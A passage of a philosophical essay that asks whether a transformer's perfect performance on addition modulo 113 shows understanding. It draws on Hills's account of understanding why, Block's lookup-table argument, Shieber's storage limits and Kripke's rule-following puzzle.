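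On this account, the other abilities that come with a skill matter. The usual way to add modulo 113 is to add normally and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. A person who does this can also add without a modulus, tell which sums reach 113, and switch to a different modulus. The network's skill comes with none of these abilities. On its circles, 126 and 13 are the same point, so its method never produces the ordinary sum.

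Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston on beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then realise they wanted understanding rather than a list. Someone who wondered why modular addition works as it does would be in much the same position if given the network's 12,769 answers.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Kristian González Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt propose a test that measures understanding by behaviour, using questions at several levels. Some ask for information, some for an explanation, and others ask how things would differ under other conditions. The network can answer "What is 55 + 71?" but not "Why?" or "What if the modulus were 114?", so it would get a perfect score on only one small part of the easiest level. A benchmark can therefore be entirely behavioural without treating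 accuracy as understanding.

A benchmark of real science can only sample the possible questions, and Queloz and Beckmann warn that a model can score well on benchmarks by relying on shortcuts. A language model may also reach one level without another, for example by explaining an idea well and then failing to apply it.

### The network on Hills's list

Alison Hills gives a more exact list of abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). She thinks understanding why something is so takes more than knowing the reason. This fits a common intuition, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, that understanding demands more intellectual sophistication than closely related states. A pupil might know from her teacher that 55 + 71 comes to 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. She could repeat this perfectly and still be unable to use it.

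According to Hills, someone who understands can control and work with the relationship between a fact and its reason, an ability she calls *cognitive control*. Her account concerns what a person can do with a reason, while some accounts tie understanding to compressing many cases into one rule. The table applies her six abilities to the network, taking 55 + 71 = 13 as the fact and "126 is 13 more than 113" as the reason.

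| Ability | What it would involve here | Does the network have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the fact | Take in a teacher's account of why the answer is 13 | No, its only inputs are numbers to add |
| Explain the fact in one's own words | Say that 126 is 13 more than 113 | No, it outputs a single number |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Infer 13 on being told that the ordinary sum is 13 more than 113 | Not as stated, because it cannot receive the reason |
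| Draw the matching conclusion in similar cases | Infer 27 for 60 + 80 from the fact that 140 is 27 more than 113 | It gives 27, but from the two numbers |
| Give the reason when told the fact | Answer "Why is it 13?" | No |
| Give the matching reason in similar cases | Answer "Why is it 27?" | No |

The network comes closest to meeting Hills's account on similar cases, where it gets every sum right and is more reliable than any person. But the ability Hills describes is drawing a conclusion from a reason, and the network is given only a question to answer.

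We could generously count the two input numbers as the reason, since the answer is 13 because the inputs were 55 and 71. The network would then have two of the six abilities, because it could draw the conclusion both in this case and in similar ones. It still could not get from an answer back to a reason. An examiner could find every pair that gives 13 by running all the pairs through the network, but that ability would belong to the examiner. Even on this generous reading, the network's abilities are limited to modulus 113. Hills also requires someone who understands to believe both the fact and the explanation, which is even harder to establish for this network.

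On that reading, the two abilities we might grant the network are just the ones that anything able to add modulo 113 would have. They are good evidence that the network knows how to add, at least in the everyday sense, but almost no evidence that it understands why the sums come out as they do. So someone who judges understanding purely by performance can say that the network knows how to add but lacks that understanding. We would say the same about a person who could produce sums but, however we questioned her, could neither follow nor give a reason for any of them.

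### The missing output channel

Marking the network down for having no way to express itself may seem unfair, because a paralysed person who cannot speak may understand modular addition perfectly well. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, and Ryle held that thinking is no better or worse for being done aloud, in sign language or in silence. Most of the failures in the table seem to come from limits on the network's inputs and outputs.

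This is a fair point about evidence. If something can't take a test, its failure to pass doesn't show that it lacks the ability, but that doesn't give us any reason to think it has the ability either. With the paralysed person, we usually do have reasons. She may have discussed the subject before she lost her speech, and if someone gives her a letter board, she can spell out an explanation of what she already understood, without having to learn any arithmetic first.

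Suppose engineers gave the network enough extra output symbols to write English. The weights behind those symbols would start out random, so the network would produce gibberish. The engineers could train it on explanations until it gave good ones, but this would teach it to explain rather than reveal an ability it already had.

It isn't always clear whether a change to a network reveals an ability or creates one. The network already computes where a sum falls on each circle, so a small added component could identify 55 + 71 and 60 + 66 as equal. The network seems nearly able to do this already.

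The network could not add modulo 114 by the same method with its existing circles. The method would require circles on which 114 equal steps make a whole number of turns, but the steps on the network's circles are all measured in 113ths of a turn, and 113 and 114 have no common factor. Any extra component that gave the right answers modulo 114 would have to do much of the addition itself.

The lack of an output channel therefore explains some of the network's failures to respond, but the network still lacks some abilities. Appealing to a missing channel also makes it harder to judge understanding by performance alone. To find out whether the network has an ability it can't express, we can add a suitable output and test it, or we can examine the network's internals. The argument about modulus 114 depends on examining the internals, since nobody could have worked out the network's frequencies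 from its 12,769 answers.

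## A lookup table with the same answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass Turing's oral examination by retrieving stored replies, even to follow-up questions. If such a machine could pass any examination and still understand nothing, understanding must require more than good answers. Several computer scientists think the argument fails because the machine's storage wouldn't fit in the universe. But a lookup table for addition modulo 113 can be built, since it needs only about 11 kilobytes.

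### Block's machine

Block argues against behaviourism, roughly the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave, and he starts by looking for its best formulation. He rejects versions that rely on a human judge because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block instead defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

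The usual counterexamples don't refute this definition. A paralysed person and a clever person who plays dumb both have the capacity to reply sensibly, even if they don't use it. It also seems impossible to fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

Block's machine is meant to do that. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores all these strings. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences so far and types its fourth. It can reply sensibly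 to anything the judge says, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. He rules out only one way of producing the behaviour, so a being could work differently from us and still be intelligent. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds processed information differently.

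Block denies that his argument counts against every machine that has programmers behind it. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that very pun, in reply to that very conversation. A machine that could learn and solve problems would come up with its own. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability.

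Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not just because it echoes other people. In a note, he says it would be equally unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without any programmers. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that intelligence requires, but he doesn't think he has to, since we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

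### The argument for modular addition

For addition modulo 113, the argument is short:

1. A lookup table that holds the right answer to all 12,769 sums has complete mastery of addition modulo 113.
2. Such a table does not understand addition modulo 113.
3. Therefore, complete mastery of addition modulo 113 is not sufficient for understanding it.

The table can be a grid of 113 rows and 113 columns. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers and fits in seven bits, so the grid takes up 12,769 × 7 = 89,383 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. To answer 55 + 71, a device reads the entry in row 55, column 71, which is 13. Nobody can reasonably deny premise 1, and the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject premise 2.

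There is a good case for premise 2. The device would work the same way if we filled its grid with random numbers, so its operation has nothing to do with addition. Its entries are also independent of each other. If we change the entry for 55 + 71 to 14, the device will still answer 13 for 71 + 55.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects the corresponding premise about conversation. He imagines that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers can often make a program faster by computing results in advance and storing them, and McDermott argues that enough automatic changes of this kind could turn the model into Block's table without a team of writers. He says we should attribute to the optimised version whatever mental states we would attribute to the original. In his view, people dismiss the table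 because they look at the simple search program and ignore the table as a whole.

With modular addition, we can do this by running the trained network on all 12,769 pairs and storing its answers. The resulting table is identical, bit for bit, to one that a typist copied from a printed sheet. So if the network understands addition and the optimisation preserves its understanding, the typist's table understands addition too, unless two identical devices can differ in understanding because of where they came from. It seems more plausible that the optimisation preserves the answers and loses whatever understanding there was. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the intelligence of Block's table out of hand, which is fair for a table too big to imagine. But a grid of 12,769 numbers is much easier to grasp, and it contains little that could make up a mind we hadn't noticed.

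One could also reject premise 2 by saying that the table at least knows how to add modulo 113, because knowing how just means reliably getting the right answers. This is consistent, but anyone who credits the network with know-how purely because of its score has to credit the table as well. That would be reasonable for some tasks. Someone who has memorised the French words for a hundred animals knows those words, because there is no underlying rule to learn. But addition does have an underlying rule, which the table doesn't use.

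Avigad and Hills could accept the whole argument, since both think understanding takes much more than right answers to sums. For them, it refutes only the view that narrow performance is enough.

### Two networks with the same answers

A printed grid and a trained transformer differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. A better comparison is between two networks with the same layout, one that stores the whole table and one that uses a general method. Training is unlikely to produce such a pair, because networks trained on most of the real addition table come to rely on the general method, as they did for Varma and colleagues. But we can set the weights by hand, and the pair described here is a construction of that kind, not an experimental result.

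Suppose both networks have 226 input switches, 113 for the first number and 113 for the second, so that each sum turns on exactly two. Each network also has a middle layer of 12,769 neurons and an output score for each of the 113 possible answers. The neurons work like the trained network's, and each adds a constant to its weighted inputs.

In the *table network*, every sum has its own neuron. The neuron for 55 + 71 gets 1 if the switch for a first number of 55 is on, 1 if the switch for a second number of 71 is on, and a constant of −1. It outputs 1 if both switches are on and 0 otherwise. Its only outgoing connection adds to the score for 13.

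The *rule network* needs just three of its neurons, and the rest have weights of zero. The switch for each number $n$ feeds $n$ into all three, so each receives the ordinary sum $a+b$. With suitable constants, they output

$$h_1 = a+b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-112), \qquad h_3 = \max(0,\, a+b-113).$$

The difference $h_2 - h_3$ is 0 if the ordinary sum is 112 or less and 1 if it is 113 or more. So

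$$r = h_1 - 113\,(h_2 - h_3)$$

is the ordinary sum with 113 taken off when necessary, which is the right answer. The network gives each candidate $c$ the score $2cr - c^2$. This is a weighted sum of the three outputs plus a constant, because $c$ is a fixed number for each candidate. It also equals $r^2 - (r-c)^2$, which is highest when $c = r$. For 55 + 71, the neurons output 126, 14 and 13, so $r = 13$. The score for 13 is 169, and the scores for 12 and 14 are both 168.

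Both networks get all 12,769 sums right. If we multiply all their scores by a large enough number, they also give every right answer a probability very close to 1. An examiner who can only ask for sums cannot tell which is which.

Someone who can alter the networks could easily tell them apart. Deleting one neuron from the table network removes its answer to one sum. If we delete $h_2$ from the rule network, it wrongly answers 112 to all 6,328 sums that reach 113. Making the outgoing weights of $h_1$ just 1% too large causes the rule network to get most of the table wrong, while the same change to the table network's outgoing weights doesn't affect its answers. Changing the modulus to 114, however, takes less work in the rule network. We would have to add the new number and replace 112 and 113 with 113 and 114 in the formulas. In the table network, we would have to rewrite the entries for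 all 6,328 sums that reach 113 and add 227 new ones.

A defender of the performance account could say that a network's responses to damage and retraining are also part of its performance, since these are further circumstances in which its dispositions can show. If so, the account can distinguish the two networks after all, without mentioning how either is organised.

These results, however, are for altered networks. Block notes that Jimmy Carter could have borne children if surgeons had given him a womb, but this doesn't mean he had the capacity to do so. Likewise, what a network would do after engineers rewrote its weights may be an ability it could have had, not one it has. The line isn't sharp, because people also change when they learn, and we count the ability to learn among their abilities, though a frozen network can't learn on its own.

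A more serious difficulty is that we can't tell from the results which network to prefer. If holding up under damage were the mark of understanding, we would clearly prefer the table network. We read the rule network's collapse as a good sign because it shows that thousands of sums depend on the same few parts. We are then using behaviour to learn about internal organisation, which is what we care about. A defender could count only the tests that favour the rule network, such as the change of modulus, but would need a reason for choosing them that didn't come from knowing how the two networks work.

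### Tables too big to exist

The performance account might do better if it required more than correct answers. Requiring explanations wouldn't be enough, because we could store those in the table too. A hundred characters for each sum would take about 1.3 megabytes, and the device would understand no more than before. We could also add the sums for every modulus up to 1,000, which makes about 334 million entries and still fits easily on a phone. To exceed what a table can hold, we need questions whose parts combine freely, so that each extra part multiplies the number of possibilities. A table for adding ten numbers modulo 113, for example, would need about $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ entries.

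In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque uses this kind of growth to argue against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Levesque replaces it with a *Summation Room*, in which a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their totals. One possible rule book, Book A, is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach the total. Levesque agrees with Searle that someone using this book wouldn't be adding. But Book A would need $10^{200}$ entries, and he estimates that the universe has about $10^{100}$ atoms.

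Storing only some of the answers doesn't help. A table of $10^{20}$ answers, roughly the limit of what Levesque thought anyone could build in 2009, would have a one in $10^{180}$ chance of containing the answer for a random list.

Book B, which could exist, contains a ten-by-ten grid with the sums of single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. It is short enough to memorise, and Levesque claims that someone who learnt it would really be adding, even if they had never heard of addition. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which the person uses repeatedly to work through the list. Levesque counts this as addition too, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. He thinks that any procedure that could actually produce these totals would have to take the numbers apart, work on the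 pieces and put the results together, and that we would call this addition. So in his view nobody could fake the Summation Room, let alone a long conversation in Chinese.

For conversation, Shieber works out how long a test would have to be to rule out a machine like Block's. He takes the smallest region that current physics allows for one bit and fills the whole accessible universe with such regions, which gives about $10^{184}$ bits. To be generous, he rounds this up to $10^{200}$. English carries about one bit per character, so a table of $10^{200}$ bits can cover conversations of only

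$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670$$

characters, or about 140 words. People speak that much in less than a minute. The exact size of the universe hardly matters, because at Shieber's rate of 16.7 bits per second, each further second of conversation multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000.

A machine the size of the universe would also be slow to fetch its replies, since no signal can travel faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, finds that this delay lowers the limit from about 37 seconds to 27. A stricter physical bound, which ties the information in a region to its surface area, lowers the limit to 18 seconds. For a sphere with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

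Shieber also needs to generalize from the conversations a judge has heard to the ones nobody has tried, and he uses random sampling to do it. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it replies sensibly in at least 75% of $k$ randomly chosen ones is below $e^{-k/16}$. That is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and one in $10^{27}$ for a thousand. This assumes that the judge samples evenly from all possible conversations. A judge who keeps to familiar topics tests only a small part of them, which a much smaller store of replies might cover.

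Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large. He estimated that an hour's test might involve $10^{1500}$ strings, but replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit applies however finely matter divides. But he grants that Block is "right in principle" and that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only that Block's example gives us no practical reason to doubt the intelligence of a machine that passes.

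Computer scientists could also define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block notes that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He adds that the size limit wouldn't exclude every machine that seems unintelligent. A computer that predicted your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body might not need exponential storage, and he doubts that it would be thinking. According to Shieber, Block has since said that this last suggestion goes too far.

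Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why a program's size might matter for more than practical reasons. A table in the observable universe can hold at most about $10^{122}$ bits. If a compact program passed the Turing test, we would have to explain how it managed with so little, and the natural explanation would be that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting, but he takes no position on the further claim, made by some, that the program would have a mind *because* it is compact and that an enormous table with exactly the same replies would not. He uses complexity only to argue about what machines could do in practice.

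### When the table fits

None of this applies to addition modulo 113. A question contains less than 14 bits, compared with the 670 that Shieber's argument requires, and anyone could type out the whole table. Aaronson's contrast between slow and exponential growth doesn't apply either, because the modulus is fixed and so the task doesn't grow. Pruss (2024) proposes to save the Turing test by limiting a machine's memory to within about a factor of ten of a human's, but an 11-kilobyte table would easily meet that limit.

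A stricter size limit would exclude the network before it excluded the table. The trained network's middle layer has 512 neurons, each of which reads 128 values and contributes to 128 others, so this layer alone has 131,072 weights. Even at one bit each, these weights would take up 16 kilobytes, which is more than the whole table. The network is this large even though it learnt a version of a rule that can be written in one line. We therefore can't argue that the network had no room for a table and so must be using a general method.

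Levesque saw that his reply has this limit. He says that if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and someone looked up each answer in one step from a memorised table, we would not say that they knew how to add. So he accepts the equivalent of premise 2 for tasks that are small enough. He thinks the table falls short because we expect a general competence. Book B needs only small changes to handle longer lists, while the one-step table doesn't show how to add them. This is a reason to deny that the table understands addition, but it is also a reason to doubt that the trained network does, since its circles work only for modulus 113.

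Any task small enough to test completely can also be solved by a lookup table, because an examiner who can check every response against the right answer can also write those answers down. Modular addition is such a task, so we can't rule out a table even after testing every question. We can rule one out for a long conversation, but there we can test only a sample of the possible questions.

The network's final score, combined with how it was trained, is good evidence that it doesn't use a stored table. Nanda and colleagues showed their network only 30% of the sums during training, so it couldn't have memorised the other 8,939 or so answers. The chance of guessing them all correctly would be about one in $10^{18{,}352}$. We can therefore conclude, without examining its weights, that the network found some method that extends beyond its examples.

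If we delete the training records and give the frozen network to a stranger, its answers stay the same, but the stranger lacks this evidence. The stranger can't tell from the answers whether someone set the weights by hand to store the table. If understanding were just giving the right answers, the stranger would already know that the network understands modular addition, whatever its history. Right answers are evidence of understanding when memorisation is an unlikely explanation for them, either because the task is too large to store or because we know which answers the network has seen.

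## Which rule complete mastery shows the network to have learned

Even if we know that the network did not memorise its answers, we may not know what it has learned. When we say that it adds modulo 113, we credit it with a rule, and we usually expect a rule to cover more cases than anyone has tried. Much of the modern debate about what determines which rule a learner has learned goes back to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which describes a pupil learning to write out series of numbers.

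### "Now I can go on"

In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher writes out the numbers from 0, a pupil copies them, and at some point the pupil carries on alone. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must get before we can say he has mastered the system, and thinks nobody can state a limit. One might reply that understanding is the state that produces the right answers, "the source of the correct use", rather than the answers themselves.

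Wittgenstein looks for such a state. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and exclaims "Now I can go on!" The watcher may have found the formula $n^2 + n - 1$, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or recognised the series. He may also have continued it without thinking anything in particular. None of these can be what understanding is, since he could understand without any one of them, and the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. The circumstances justify the watcher in saying that he can go on, for instance that he has learnt algebra and used such formulas before.

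Wittgenstein also remarks that if knowing something is a state of an apparatus, such as the brain, there ought to be two ways to tell whether the apparatus is in that state, by seeing what it does and by knowing how it is built. Teachers can go only by a pupil's behaviour, but we also know how the network is built, thanks to the analysis by Nanda and colleagues. But Wittgenstein doubts that a machine's construction settles everything either. We talk as if its future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts could bend, break or melt. A drawing of a machine can represent one way of moving only because we have learnt to read it that way.

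Later the pupil learns to add 2 repeatedly, and the teacher tests him up to 1000. Beyond that he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally takes "add 2" as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Every answer he gave in the tests fits his rule as well as ours. Explaining "add 2" with a further rule may not help, because he could take that rule in an unexpected way too.

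### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sharper puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of all his formulations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* notes. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

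$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. She disputes only which function you meant in the past, since all your past sums fit both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), she lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and your mind. If you still can't find a fact that made plus the function you meant, she concludes that no such fact exists, in which case no fact settles what you mean now either.

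The most widely discussed answer appeals to dispositions. On this view, you meant plus because you would have said 125 if asked. Kripke objects that your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before taking them in, and a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits everything you are disposed to do. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is fragile even on Alpha Centauri, which it will never reach, so a disposition can extend to cases that never arise. But Paul Boghossian points out that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature. To add the longest numbers, you might need a brain the size of the universe, and what you would do with that brain tells us little about the dispositions you have.

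Kripke's other objection is that if a person means whatever function he is disposed to compute, his systematic errors count as correct answers. Someone who always forgets to carry, for example, will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call this a mistake, but on this view he means a different function and has answered correctly. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers a person stably gives in normal conditions, such as when he is sober and rested. Warren's critics reply that even if a person reliably gives the sum in such conditions, it doesn't follow that he meant the sum.

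### What checking every pair settles

During training, the network was in much the same position as Wittgenstein's pupil. Its roughly 3,830 training pairs left about 8,939 others open, and each of those could have any of 113 answers. So about

$$113^{8{,}939} \approx 10^{18{,}352}$$

complete tables agree with every example it saw, and all but one of them are rivals to modular addition in the way that quus is a rival to plus. Assuming that the order of the two numbers makes no difference rules out most of these tables but still leaves around 3,180 answers open. The network settled on one table. Weight decay and the rest of the training procedure help to explain why, but that is a causal explanation, and it doesn't show that the examples themselves favoured this table over the others.

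With strong enough assumptions, very few examples can determine a whole function. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions on lists, such as the one that reverses a list. It assumes that replacing or removing certain elements gives the same result whether we do it before or after applying the function. Under this assumption, knowing that [2, 3] becomes [3, 2] is enough to determine the function's output for every other list, however long. Similarly, in modular addition, if we assume that raising either number by 1 always raises the answer by 1, with 0 following 112, then 55 + 71 = 13 determines the other 12,768 answers. But a sceptic can ask what justifies such assumptions, as Lewis and colleagues concede about their own.

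We don't need such assumptions once we have checked every pair, because only one table fits all the answers. Kripke's point about finite dispositions doesn't apply inside the domain, because the network has a disposition to answer every question it can take, and we have seen all the answers. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, says Kripke's difficulty for computing machines concerns functions with an infinite domain, and argues that the standard account of computation can resolve it even for those functions.

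The problem of error is harder to solve. The two-layer networks that averaged 99.6% gave about 51 wrong answers each. We could say that such a network adds and makes 51 mistakes, or that it perfectly computes a slightly different function. We choose the first description because its trainers wanted it to add. When we call the perfect network's answers right, we are also relying on what its trainers wanted.

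Kripke's doubt about rival rules now applies only outside the table. One rival rule agrees with addition modulo 113 when both numbers are below 113 and gives 5 otherwise. The network's answers fit both rules, and we can't test it on 113 because it has no symbol for that number. Someone who understands addition modulo 113 can usually also work out that 200 + 300 comes to 48, or that 55 + 71 would come to 12 if the modulus were 114.

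Boghossian's reply to Blackburn applies with even more force to the question of what the network would do if it had a symbol for 113. Engineers could add one, but they would have to choose the 128 stored values that go with it. If they copied the values for 0, the network would correctly treat 113 as 0. If they copied the values for 5, it would treat 113 as 5. Whether the network handled 113 correctly would therefore depend on the engineers' grasp of the rule.

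The philosopher David Lewis agreed with the commonsense reply to Kripke that adding large numbers really is going on in the same way as before. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction". James Shaw similarly holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of our clearly good answers. On this view, we could say that the network's rule extends to 113, since one more equal step after 112 lands on 0 on each of its circles.

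But a lookup table with the same 12,769 answers can be extended to larger numbers in the same most uniform way, so if that were enough for following the rule, the table would follow it too. Someone who wants to say that only the network follows the rule must therefore appeal to how it reaches its answers, and there may be more than one correct description of that. It seems simpler to say that the network has learned a definite function on 113 symbols and no rule for larger numbers. Kripke's conclusion is shocking when applied to people because we are sure that we mean plus, but we have no such certainty about the network.

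Ordinary addition has an infinite domain, and a quus-like boundary can appear in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports models that added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from the literature often moved the boundary to longer numbers but did not remove it. This is evidence that those models had not learned a fully general method. But it doesn't confirm Kripke's scepticism, because his sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that had passed at every length anyone tried.

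Kripke's own solution gives up the search for a fact about the individual. Roughly, someone can be said to mean addition if his answers agree with the community's often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. The network easily meets this standard within its table. Wittgenstein also requires a custom. Training may cause a person to react to a signpost in a certain way, but he goes by the signpost only because people have a custom of using signposts. The frozen network was trained but takes no part in a custom. Barman and colleagues similarly argue that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a fixed record of judgments. They add that a shared practice settles which answers are correct but doesn't show what capacity produces them.

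### The same table with other labels

So far we have assumed that the network's symbols stand for numbers, but nothing in its input marks their order or size. If we shuffled the labels the same way in the inputs and answers, the network would face exactly the same problem, because its random starting weights don't favour any symbol.

Here is addition modulo 5 with letters in place of numbers:

| + | A | B | C | D | E |
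|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | D | A | E | C | B |
| **B** | A | B | C | D | E |
| **C** | E | C | A | B | D |
| **D** | C | D | B | E | A |
| **E** | B | E | D | A | C |

A reader can partly decode the table. Adding B changes nothing, so B must be 0. If we guess that D is 1 and keep adding D, we get E, A, C and then B, so E is 2, A is 3 and C is 4. All 25 entries fit. If we guess instead that E is 1 and keep adding E, we get C, D, A and then B, so C is 2, D is 3 and A is 4. All 25 entries fit again. For example, the entry D + D = E is 1 + 1 = 2 on the first reading and 3 + 3 = 1 on the second. There are four such readings, because any letter except B could be 1.

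The same thing happens modulo 113. If we multiply every number by 14, for example, each correct sum remains correct, because $14a + 14b = 14(a+b)$. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works, so 112 ways of reading the symbols as numbers fit every instance, and complete mastery doesn't show that the symbol we print as "1" stands for one.

Looking inside the network doesn't help us choose between the readings, because the frequencies of its circles depend on how we read the symbols. The frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 if we read the symbols in the usual way, but 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54 if the symbol printed as $n$ stands for $14n$.

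Relabelling can also turn one operation into another. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, and we multiply powers by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is $3^4$ and 17 is $3^5$ modulo 113, so their product is $3^9$, which is 21. The exponents start again from zero at 112. So the multiplication table modulo 113 for the numbers 1 to 112 is the addition table modulo 112 with different labels. If a network masters this table, its answers equally support the descriptions that it has learned to multiply modulo 113 and that it has learned to add modulo 112.

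### Is the task about numbers?

All the readings share the structure of a *cyclic group*. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. How we bracket a longer combination must not affect the result, one member must leave unchanged any member it is combined with, and every member must have a partner that cancels it. A group is *cyclic* if we can reach every member by repeatedly combining a single member with itself or its partner, as we did with D. Any two cyclic groups of the same size differ only in their labels. Complete mastery therefore shows at most that the network has the structure of a cyclic group with 113 members.

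A structuralist about mathematics would say that this is no limitation. On this view, arithmetic is about structures, and a number is just a position in one. The Romans wrote V for the same number we write as 5. If the network has the whole structure of addition modulo 113, the structuralist would say that its symbols stand for numbers just as V did.

This reply works against changes of notation, but less clearly against the 112 readings. The whole numbers have a first member and a next one after each, so every number has its own position. In the network's group, only zero has a distinct position, and the other 112 members are interchangeable. Even a structuralist should therefore hesitate to say that the network deals with the number 55. If the network also multiplied with the same symbols, only one reading would fit both the addition and multiplication tables, because 1 is the only number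 that changes nothing when we multiply by it. We would then have more reason to say that the network does arithmetic modulo 113.

Others will object that the network never counts anything. In Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, a builder's assistant knows the words "one" to "ten" by heart. When the builder calls "Five slabs!", the assistant goes to the slabs, says the words up to "five" and takes a slab for each word. Someone who learns modular addition can usually count objects like this already, and can count three hours on from eleven o'clock. The network's symbol for 55 isn't connected to any group of fifty-five things. Wittgenstein describes a similar case in *Philosophical Investigations*, in which two people yell and stamp their feet in a way that some rules would translate into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game.

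The structuralist can answer that counting is an application of arithmetic and not part of its content. Mathematicians study many groups that nobody has ever applied to anything. But those mathematicians learned to count first, so their example doesn't show that someone could understand addition without any use for numbers.

It is also unclear what such a use would change. We could connect the network to a clock with 113 marks, so that it takes the hand's position and a number of steps as inputs, and its output moves the hand. Its symbols would then have a use, but its weights would not have changed. If that were enough for it to understand addition, two identical networks could differ in understanding because only one of them ran a clock. Many philosophers accept that what a word means can depend on the surroundings, but fewer would say that whether somebody understands the word can depend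 on them too.

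## Accounts that require internal organisation

Many philosophers would say that understanding something means grasping how the facts about it are connected. On this view, someone who knows the facts about a war but doesn't see which events led to which does not understand the war. This suggests that a lookup table for addition modulo 113 falls short of a network that gives the same answers, because the table stores each answer separately while the network computes them all from a common structure. It remains unclear whether having such a structure is the same as grasping it.

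### Connections, unification and compression

Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm has a similar view. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher are more specific about which links matter. In 1974, Friedman argued that science improves our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. Newton's laws did this for falling cannonballs and orbiting planets, which had seemed largely unrelated. Kitcher adds that science improves understanding by reusing a few patterns of argument.

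Someone with only the lookup table must accept each of the 12,769 facts separately, but someone with the rule can derive them all in the same way. Ioannis Votsis distinguishes a unified theory from a list by whether evidence for one part also supports the others. He calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins claims that do not support each other.

Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression, which roughly means having a compact representation from which one can work out a lot of useful information. This is close to unification, but it has an advantage here because computer scientists can measure compression, at least approximately.

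### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz build on these accounts. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what each connects, arrange them in a hierarchy, and look inside neural networks for structures that could make these connections.

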